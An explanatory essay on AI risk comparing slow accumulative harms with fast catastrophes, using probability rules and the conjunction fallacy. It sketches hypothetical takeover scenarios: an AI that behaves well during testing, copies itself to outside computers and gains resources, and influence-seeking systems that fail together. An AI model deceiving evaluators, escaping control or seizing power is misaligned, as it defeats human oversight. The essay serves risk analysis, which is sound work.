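# How plausible are slow-moving AI harms compared with fast AI catastrophes? Judging scenarios that need several assumptions at once

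## What are slow-moving AI harms and fast AI catastrophes, and what does it mean to call one plausible?

A slow-moving AI harm is damage from artificial intelligence that builds up over years or decades without a single event causing it. A fast AI catastrophe is a very large-scale disaster that unfolds within days to a few years. People who worry about AI disagree over which deserves more concern, and part of the disagreement is about probability. A scenario of either kind holds only if all its stated assumptions hold, and observers differ over how likely those assumptions are, individually and together.

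In a slow scenario, companies might sell AI companions, chat programs that play the part of a friend or partner, and tune them to hold people's attention. Millions of users spend hours a day with them, and many find it hard to stop even as their sleep, work and friendships suffer. Legislators take years to pass a law, and by then the products have changed. The harm builds up gradually, so nobody can name the day it happened. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe how slow harm could develop for one person, who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies increasingly match the explanations the user already accepts, and other explanations become harder to consider. Li, Jiang and Liu offer this as an illustration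 and do not claim that it happens with every system. They also point to research in which users of AI companions felt less lonely for a while after using them.

In a fast scenario, a company trains an AI system far more capable than its predecessors. The system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, behaves well during testing, copies itself to computers outside the company, and gains money and access to infrastructure. Within months it controls so much that no government can switch it off.

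### From bangs and whimpers to decisive and accumulative risk

The distinction is older than today's AI systems. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four classes. A bang is a relatively sudden disaster that causes the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth. In a crunch, humanity survives but never becomes "posthuman", his word for a civilisation that technology has radically transformed. A shriek is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow range of what would have been desirable. A whimper is a posthuman civilisation that gradually but irrevocably drifts until almost nothing that people value is left.

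AI appears in more than one of these classes. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the bangs, and he lists one that takes over and carries out faulty goals among the shrieks. The AI companions in the first sketch do not fit any of the classes. Whimpers begin only after civilisation has become posthuman, and Bostrom's main example is an evolutionary contest in which beings that spend resources on unproductive pleasures lose out to beings that do not.

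Later writers used the same terms more loosely. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued that failure would probably not match the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He described a failure in two parts, a slow one that creates the conditions for a sudden one. In the first, his "whimper", machine learning makes society far better at pursuing what it can measure, such as profit or reported crime, than at pursuing what people actually want, and human reasoning slowly loses its influence over where society is going. In the second, his "bang", training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so serves them. During a period of stress, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, many of these systems fail together and humans cannot recover.

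In the comments under his post, Christiano wrote that an onlooker might find the slow phase quite brief, with perhaps on the order of a year between it and an outright takeover. Carl Shulman, replying to him, doubted that the in-between condition could last at all. He thought people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything.

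In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh supplied the two terms that academic writers now use, "decisive" and "accumulative". Her decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or irreversibly ruin its potential. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, sorts systemic risks under the same two headings. Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses differ mainly in their causes. Her diagram comparing the two paths has a time axis without units, which she calls purely illustrative, and an accumulative catastrophe can still finish very quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs no trigger, in which humans lose influence over the economy,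 culture and the state as AI replaces them there.

So the two kinds overlap. Li and colleagues likewise write that incidents and long-run patterns are different ways to examine risk, and that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. Anyone who puts one number on slow harms and another on fast catastrophes must first decide which category includes a long erosion that ends suddenly, or they will count that scenario twice.

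### Speed and severity

A slow harm can be mild or severe. Bostrom measured the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability, but did not include speed.

Many fast harms are local. A faulty self-driving car can kill a pedestrian in a second. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, according to a figure cited by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, which is a serious loss but far from the end of civilisation. Slow harms vary just as much in severity. AI companions might take up a few hours of most users' week, or they might leave a generation much lonelier. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points of a single gradual process. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks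 towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources to goals they chose.

Speed and severity are linked because a slow harm gives people time to respond. They can pass laws, file lawsuits, build better products, or stop using the harmful ones. This should make the harm less likely to become extreme. How much less likely is an empirical question, and Bostrom noted that some gradual processes may be impossible to stop once they are under way.

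### The same threshold and the same deadline

Comparing probabilities first requires a severity threshold, which is how bad an outcome must be to count. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "catastrophic" as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risks as a subset. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), even a civilisation-scale disaster is not existential if humans survive, keep or can restore enough of civilisation's capabilities, and keep or can regain meaningful control over their lives. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption therefore falls well short of showing that it could cause extinction.

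*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the higher bar, arguing that Bostrom set it needlessly high and so downgraded events that would cause mass suffering across the planet. In Bostrom's own example, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would count as an "endurable" risk, though he calls it extremely horrible. Either bar can be defended, but it is harder to defend using the low one for slow harms and the high one for fast harms.

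The claim "AI causes some lasting social harm by 2100" is more probable than "AI causes human extinction by 2030", regardless of how quickly either harm unfolds. Extinction would itself be a lasting social harm, and 2030 comes before 2100, so the first claim is true in every future where the second is true. Lowering the threshold for harm or extending the deadline can't make a claim less probable. These choices can also favor fast catastrophes. "A sudden AI accident kills a hundred people by 2100" is much more probable than "humans have lost all influence over the economy by 2030", but this doesn't show that fast catastrophes are generally more likely than slow harms.

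Comparing a slow harm with a fast catastrophe can mislead when the two differ in severity and deadline. In an invented example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance to lasting social harm by 2100 and a 0.5% chance to extinction by 2030, so the slow harm looks 160 times as probable as the fast catastrophe. When asked about several million deaths by 2100, the same forecaster gives 6% to the slow route and 8% to the fast one. The forecaster's beliefs haven't changed, but the second comparison uses the same severity and deadline for both routes.

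The choice of deadline needs care even when it is the same for both. A harm that takes thirty years to develop cannot be complete by 2030, so an early deadline rules it out in advance. A later deadline gives the slow harm time to develop, but it also gives a sudden disaster more years in which to occur. The forecaster also has to define what must happen by the deadline. In the slow half of his story, Christiano allows that there may be no definite point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. A forecaster could ask when the damage is complete or when it becomes irreversible. Those dates might be days apart for a takeover but decades apart for a gradual loss of influence.

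### Plausible and probable

A scenario is plausible if it tells a coherent causal story that known facts do not rule out. Its probability is expressed as a number. A dozen incompatible scenarios can all be plausible, but their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Plausibility also changes as knowledge grows. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was plausible then, but physics has since ruled it out.

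Bales claims only that an AI "polycrisis" is plausible, not that it is the most probable future. In a polycrisis, several harms from AI interact until together they amount to a catastrophe. He compares his work with NASA's study of how a space mission might go wrong, which looks for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without trying to prove that any of them will occur. He also sets aside the ways in which AI might help, for example by strengthening cyber defence. That is reasonable in a search for dangers, but a probability estimate would have to include the benefits. Citing Bales as evidence that slow catastrophe is more likely than fast catastrophe misreads him. Kasirzadeh is similarly restrained and leaves the probabilistic treatment of such risks to separate work.

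Critics sometimes treat plausibility and probability as the same thing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that holds it back, so that society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He concludes that their scenarios are limited in both plausibility and probability. His conclusion about probability is better supported. A scenario in which resistance fails is still coherent, but the failure of resistance is a further assumption with its own probability. Kulveit and colleagues partly address this assumption. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies growing rich from AI could use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

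In ordinary speech "plausible" often means only "feels realistic", and that feeling is a poor guide. Bostrom suspected a "good-story bias", in which films and novels make dramatic scenarios familiar, so people overrate them and underrate dull ones. This bias doesn't always favour fast catastrophes over slow ones. Bostrom's own example of a neglected scenario is a fast one, in which humankind goes extinct suddenly and without warning, and it would make a bad film because nobody gets to fight back. Li and colleagues do argue, however, that a vivid disaster is easier to communicate than a gradual harm.

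A scenario can be fully plausible and still very improbable. Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, as one would expect if a scenario can be no more probable than its least likely assumption. Wei Dai, another commenter on the post, added that AI could go wrong in so many ways that a single story might not capture most of the risk. A disjunction, the event that at least one of several things happens, is at least as probable as the most likely of them. Setting one detailed takeover story against "slow harm of any kind" is therefore another unequal comparison.

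### Degrees of belief and how they depend on each other

We can't calculate the rate of AI takeovers from past cases, so probability in this debate means degree of belief, or in Bostrom's words the "best current subjective estimate". It runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Giving a scenario a probability of 0.1 means being as confident in it as in drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. In this sense, there was a genuine risk in 1945 that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even though we now know that this was impossible.

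A conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability of B given that A is true. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance of heavy snow tonight, and the local school closes with probability 0.5 if it snows and 0.01 if it does not. The chance of a closure is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.108. The chance of both snow and a closure is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.108, as if snow and closures were unrelated, would give about 0.02, roughly a fifth of the right answer.

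That connection is called dependence, which means that the truth of one thing changes the probability of the other. Here it is positive, because snow makes a closure more likely. Snow also makes the neighbours less likely to cycle to work. That dependence is negative, so multiplying the separate probabilities of snow and cycling gives too high a probability that both happen. The order of the two letters also matters. The probability of a closure given snow is 0.5, while the probability of snow given a closure is 0.1 divided by 0.108, or about 0.93.

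The companion scenario also needs two things at the same time, serious harm and weak regulation. If visible harm pushes legislators to act, the two are negatively dependent and less likely to occur together than if they were independent. If profits from the products pay for lobbying against new laws, the dependence is positive.

Bales's argument is also conditional. He assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change comes slowly enough for humans to engage with it, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Suppose a reader gives these assumptions a joint probability of 0.5, and gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1 if they hold. The polycrisis route then contributes 0.05 to the reader's total probability of catastrophe. The remaining 0.5 covers futures that Bales set aside, including most fast-takeover scenarios.

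## Why can a scenario be no more probable than its least likely assumption?

The companion scenario comes true only if addictive products spread and regulation stays weak. In some futures the products spread but legislators act in time, so the scenario does not happen. The scenario therefore cannot be more probable than the spread of the products, and by the same reasoning it cannot be more probable than weak regulation.

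### The proof

Imagine a list of every way the future could go, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of A is the total for all the futures in which A holds. B holds in some of those futures and fails in the rest, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). Since P(A and not B) cannot be negative, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). By the same argument, it cannot exceed P(B), so a scenario that needs both assumptions can be no more probable than the less likely one. Each further assumption either lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged.

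The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and describe it as perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. Bar-Hillel and Neter (2012) treat it as a special case of the extension rule, under which A cannot be more probable than B if every case of A is also a case of B. This holds whatever A and B are about and whether or not one causes the other, and it applies to degrees of belief as well as frequencies. Someone who gives weak regulation a probability of 0.2, but gives 0.3 to both weak regulation and the spread of addictive products happening, holds contradictory beliefs. At least one of the numbers has to change, though the rule doesn't determine which.

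P(A and B) equals P(A) exactly when A has no chance of happening without B. Let A be "an AI takes over by 2040" and B be "an AI capable of taking over exists by 2040". A takeover cannot happen without a capable AI, so adding B to the scenario doesn't make it less probable. A scenario with many assumptions is as probable as its least likely assumption only if that assumption guarantees all the others. Usually it doesn't, so the scenario is less probable than any of its assumptions.

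### How far below the cap?

The separate probabilities of A and B are not enough to work out the probability of both. Let A be "the first coin lands heads", with probability 0.5, and let B be a statement that also has probability 0.5. If B is "a second coin lands heads", the probability of both is 0.25. If B is "the first coin lands tails", the probability of both is 0. If B is "the first coin does not land tails", the probability of both is 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) makes the general point that P(A and B) is not a function of P(A) and P(B).

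What is missing is the conditional probability. The chain rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

This rule gave the chance of both snow and a school closure. For three assumptions it becomes P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B), and each further factor is conditional on all the assumptions before it. As long as this holds, the order of the assumptions doesn't change the answer. A forecaster can multiply the separate probabilities only if the assumptions are independent, which for two assumptions means that P(B|A) equals P(B). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies the chain rule to existential risk, multiplying the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that, given that catastrophe, humanity fails to avoid a permanent existential outcome. As the paper points out, this step doesn't assume independence.

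A forecaster who has no idea of P(B|A) can still put limits on the answer. The probability that at least one of A and B happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because adding the two separate probabilities counts the overlap twice. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the overlap must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. Together with the conjunction rule, this gives

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

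If one colleague comes to the office four days out of five and another comes three days out of five, they are both there on at least two days and at most three. These limits hold however they choose their days. Without more information, the limits can't be any tighter, because some schedules give an overlap of two days and others give three.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let S be "addictive AI products spread widely" and W be "regulation stays weak". Suppose S has a probability of 0.6 and W a probability of 0.5. The probability that both happen is then at least 0.1 and at most 0.5.

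If S and W are independent, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. But they might share a cause. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be lax or strict. In a lax climate, S and W each have a probability of 0.8. In a strict one, S has a probability of 0.4 and W of 0.2. The overall probabilities are still 0.6 for S and 0.5 for W. If S and W are independent within each climate, they occur together with probability 0.64 in the lax climate and 0.08 in the strict one, which averages to 0.36.

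Now suppose instead that when addictive products spread, parents sue and legislators hold hearings, so regulation stays weak in only 35% of those futures. The chain rule then gives a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.35, or 0.21. Weak regulation can still have an overall probability of 0.5, but only if it occurs in 72.5% of the futures where the products do not spread and nobody has much reason to act.

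| How S and W are related | Probability of W given S | Probability of S and W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least possible overlap | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Backlash | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Shared lax climate | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Two people could agree on the separate probabilities of S and W and still disagree by a factor of nearly two about the probability of the scenario, because one expects a backlash and the other expects lax politics. They would need evidence about what legislators do when a harmful product is already popular to settle this, rather than more argument about how likely regulation is to stay weak in general. Both mechanisms could also operate at once, which would put the probability somewhere in between.

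Even the highest figure in the table leaves out a further assumption, that serious harm follows. If serious harm follows in 40% of the futures where the products spread under weak regulation, the lax-climate figure of 0.36 falls to about 0.14.

### Long lists of assumptions

Assumptions that are each likely can still be unlikely to all be true. If five independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the assumptions are not independent, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the five are always either all true or all false, and 0 if exactly one of them is false in every possible future.

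A scenario with more assumptions can still be more probable than one with fewer. Five independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.9, have a joint probability of 0.59, nearly twice that of a single assumption at 0.3. The number of assumptions also depends on how the writer divides them. "The AI gains access to money and computers" can be counted as one assumption or two without changing its probability.

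The conjunction rule ranks two scenarios only when one includes every assumption in the other. For example, "addictive products spread, regulation stays weak and loneliness doubles" cannot be more probable than "addictive products spread and regulation stays weak". The rule does not rank an AI takeover against the companion scenario, because neither is the other with assumptions added. To compare them, a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each.

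Multiplying many probabilities also magnifies small differences in judgement about each one. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four layers of safety, each of which could save humanity from destruction by AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Destruction requires all four layers to fail, so its probability is the product of their four chances of failing, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. If each chance is 50%, the product is 6.25%. At 90% it is about 66%, and at 10% it is 0.01%. Estimates for each layer that differ by a factor of nine therefore give results that differ by a factor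 of 6,561.

Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds* that even someone with no information should not give every layer a 50% chance of failing. Oversight of powerful AI would probably rely on other AI, so some forms of oversight would fail along with alignment. He splits oversight equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, rules out the first kind once alignment has failed, and gets a 75% chance that oversight fails too. This raises the chance that every layer fails from 6.25% to about 9.4%.

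His figures are slightly inconsistent. He assumes that AI-based oversight succeeds exactly when alignment does, which would make both 50% likely, yet his equal split gives oversight only 25%. The general point still holds. If oversight is more likely to work when alignment has worked, it must be less likely than average to work when alignment has failed. A forecaster who uses the average figure in the last step of the chain therefore underestimates the probability of destruction. The formula that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use requires the conditional figure, but it is easy to supply the wrong one, especially when "50%" only means "I don't know".

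### When there are several routes

Alternatives work in the opposite direction, making an outcome more probable. Suppose five independent routes lead to a disaster, each with a probability of 0.1. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one happens is about 0.41.

Adding the five probabilities would give 0.5, which is too high here because it counts futures with two or more routes more than once. The sum is correct only if no two routes can occur together. If the five always occur together, the chance of at least one is just 0.1. Bad outcomes that share a cause tend to occur together, which raises the chance that all of them happen but also the chance that none do. In the invented example, the lax climate raises the chance of S and W together from 0.30 to 0.36, but lowers the chance of at least one of them from 0.80 to 0.74.

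People who model AI risk often emphasise either conjunctive or disjunctive structures. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of each. Joseph Carlsmith models existential risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all hold, while Nate Soares models the risk as several conditions, any of which could cause a catastrophe. According to the page, both structures are simplifications, because a real disaster might need A and B together, or C alone.

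*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines the two structures in one formula, where "doom" means human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it takes over if it arrives. Takeover can then lead to doom by two paths. The first has probability p₃, and the second, which is open only if the first does not occur, has probability p₄. Humanity escapes after a takeover only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. The factor (1 − p₃) keeps the two paths from overlapping, so their probabilities can be added.

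With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two paths contribute 0.12 and 0.056, so p(doom) is about 0.18. Both paths require a takeover by transformative AI, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Adding more paths from takeover to doom can raise p(doom) in this model, but not above 0.4. In general, the total probability of an outcome cannot exceed the probability of an assumption that every path to it shares.

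Multiplying the probabilities along one route to an existential outcome leaves out the other routes, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds a second term for existential outcomes that happen without the specified catastrophe. That term may be small, but omitting it means assuming it is zero.

### Necessary conditions and sufficient premises

Assumptions can be necessary for an outcome or jointly sufficient for it, and the extension rule gives an upper bound on the outcome's probability in the first case and a lower bound in the second. If an assumption is necessary, it holds in every future where the outcome happens, so the outcome can be no more probable than the assumption. If several assumptions are jointly sufficient, the outcome happens in every future where they all hold, so it is at least as probable as all of them holding together.

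The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended an argument of the sufficient kind, for the conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It has five premises, all with 2100 as the deadline:

1. Humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, at least some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its designers want.
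4. If there is misaligned AI with this capability, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such an AI tries, it will succeed.

Dung uses "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried, so the last premise is true almost by definition. The premise could be false only if the AI tried before 2100 but did not succeed until after 2100.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. Suppose a reader gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.95, each assuming that the earlier premises are true. The product is about 0.29, so the reader must give permanent disempowerment by 2100 a probability of at least 0.29, and could consistently give it 0.4. Dung acknowledges that the joint probability of his premises is only a lower bound, because disempowerment could come about in other ways. For example, people might deliberately build AI to disempower humanity, without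 any misalignment.

Not every one of Dung's premises caps the probability of disempowerment. Premise 4 is necessary for the takeover that Dung describes, but humans could lose control of their future without it, because no AI has to attempt a takeover in the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A reader who is sure that no AI will ever try to disempower humanity can therefore reject premise 4, and Dung's argument with it, without ruling out disempowerment.

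Another version of the lower bound works even when nobody knows how the premises depend on each other. A statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Five premises at 0.9 have uncertainties of 0.1 each, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.5, or at least 0.59 if the premises are independent. With five premises at 0.8 and unknown dependence, the uncertainties add up to 1 and the lower bound is 0, though the conclusion might still be nearly certain for some other reason.

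An argument can also look weaker than it is when the sum of its uncertainties includes premises it doesn't need. In the encyclopedia's example, the conclusion is "p, and either q or r", and the premises are p, q, r and s, with uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Adding all four uncertainties shows only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 2/11. Dropping s, which has no bearing on the conclusion, raises this minimum to 6/11. Because the conclusion needs only one of q and r, their uncertainties can be given half weight, which raises the minimum to 8/11. The same reasoning applies to AI arguments that give several backup reasons for one step. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of all the backups together wrongly assumes that every one must hold, when any one would be enough.

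The opposite method, listing the ways humanity could survive, gives an upper bound on the probability of destruction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that denying any one of Dung's premises produces a survival story. If their four stories were the only ones, the probability of destruction would be the probability that all four fail. Dung suspects that the list is incomplete. For example, many misaligned AI systems of similar power might hold one another in check without humans overseeing them in any ordinary sense. One could stretch "oversight" to cover this case, but that does not help if nobody considered it when estimating the chance that oversight works. Overlooked survival stories make destruction look too probable, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound. He recommends combining it with the lower bound from arguments for destruction.

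The gap between the two bounds could be wide. Grossi considers adding a catch-all layer for unknown survival stories. If it has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible number or range for the catch-all, and probably none for destruction either. This conclusion goes too far if the aim is only an upper bound, because an extra way to survive cannot raise the probability above 6.25%.

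Both bounds depend on the forecaster's probability estimates. Overestimating the probability of Dung's premises can push the lower bound above the true risk, and overestimating the probability of the known survival stories can push the upper bound below it. Dung notes that if the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

Slow harms raise the same issue. In the invented example, the scenario "S and W" can be no more probable than weak regulation (W), which has a probability of 0.5. The broader claim that "addictive AI does lasting social harm" could be more probable than that, because the harm might also happen under strict laws. People might keep using products from abroad, or the laws might restrict the wrong features. A critic who shows that regulation will probably be strong has made one slow scenario less probable, but would need a separate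 argument against each of the others.

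## Why does a detailed scenario often seem more probable than a vague one?

Adding an assumption to a scenario can never make it more probable, but it often makes people judge it more probable. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman found it even among professional forecasters when they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

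One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect an ordinary average.)

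Students at the University of British Columbia showed a smaller gap of the same kind. Half of them estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. Their average was 3.1%, even though any flood caused by a California earthquake would also count for the first question.

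Each forecaster saw only one version, so the contradiction is between the groups rather than within any one person's answers. To be consistent, the Poland averages would need to be corrected by a factor of at least 3.4, and by more if relations could also break down without an invasion. The experiment can't show which average was wrong. The second group may have overrated a good story, or the first may have underrated a break in relations because Poland did not occur to them. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both. A detailed AI scenario can therefore help readers by pointing out a route they had overlooked, but they should then also raise their estimate for the broad outcome.

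### The Linda problem

The best-known test of the error concerns a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants read this and ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked it higher, and so did 85% of 32 doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

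Tversky and Kahneman then made the relation between the two statements more obvious. When 142 students saw only those two, 85% still chose the feminist bank teller. When the plain statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the combination higher. When students chose which statement to bet on for $10, 56% picked the combination. Most people obeyed the rule in only one group, 64 graduate students who had all passed several statistics courses, and 36% of them still broke it.

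Knowing the subject did not help much either. Practising doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. Partial paralysis is very unusual in these patients, and shortness of breath is typical. Across five problems of this type, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

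### How an added cause improves the fit

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well Linda fits each description and treat the fit as a guide to probability, a shortcut they call the representativeness heuristic. "Bank teller" fits Linda badly. Adding "feminist" improves the fit but shrinks the set of women the description covers. When a separate group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, their ranking was almost the same as the ranking by probability, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

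The detail that makes a forecast seem more probable is often a cause. For example, an invasion of Poland would explain a break in diplomatic relations that otherwise seems unprompted. In another experiment, students considered a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the error when the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men.

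Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely it is that both happen. The first probability is often much higher, and it raises people's estimate of the second. Someone reading about a takeover might think that if an AI has copied itself to thousands of outside computers, nobody could stop it. That may be right, but the probability of the story also depends on how likely the AI is to copy itself that widely.

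Adding a cause makes a scenario seem more probable, especially when readers would not have thought of that cause themselves. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the statement included a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The version with the motive covers fewer cases, because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. The effect was smaller for a sharp rise in oil prices, which is an obvious reason for Americans to use less oil. Mentioning it raised the average estimated probability of a 30% fall in consumption only from 0.22% to 0.36%.

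### Do people misunderstand the question?

Some psychologists doubt that these answers are errors. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "credible" in everyday language. People assume that what they hear in conversation is relevant, but under the mathematical meaning Linda's biography is irrelevant, because she is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller whatever she is like. Participants therefore choose a meaning that makes the biography matter, and a feminist bank teller may well be the more plausible character.

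To test this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. The students then explained the word "probability" as if to someone who spoke little German, and only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer also asked for counts instead of probabilities. Students read about 200 women who fitted Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. When a further version asked for the probability that a randomly chosen woman from the 200 was a bank teller, 16 of 24 students broke the rule. Errors were about 70 percentage points less common with counts than in the original Linda problem, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed about 30 of those points to the switch from ranking statements to estimating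 numbers, which produces fewer errors.

The result of one experiment with a die is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the words "probability" or "and". Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and offered students $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter one did. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose it. The instructions did not use the word "probability", and the options did not contain "and".

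The objection is also weaker for the forecasts than for the Linda problem. The forecasters and the students chose from a scale of percentages, so they were less likely to take "probable" to mean "believable".

### Two opponents run the test together

The word "and" can also mislead people. "We invited friends and colleagues" covers guests who are only friends or only colleagues. Someone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" this way pools the two groups, and the pooled group really is larger than the bank tellers alone. Researchers argued over this objection for years. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) defended it in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, while in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) questioned whether it was tenable.

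Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman had already tested the point in an adversarial collaboration, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, published as Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Different groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, feminists or both. Hertwig predicted that the error would vanish if the question used the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which can't be read as pooling the two groups. Kahneman predicted that the error would remain even then.

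Each was right some of the time. In the first experiment, participants also estimated the number of high school teachers, and the error appeared whether the wording was "and" or "and are". In the second, they judged a single item, and the error appeared only with "and". In the third, they also ranked and estimated five extra items, and the error again appeared with both wordings.

Kahneman concluded that comparing several groups encourages people to picture a typical member, while judging a single item lets them focus on the wording. Hertwig observed that the extra items in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the one for the "and are" wording, so a researcher could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the extra items. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override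 the picture in their heads.

In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues reran the comparison online with 1,032 people and no extra items (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*). This time the error appeared with both phrases.

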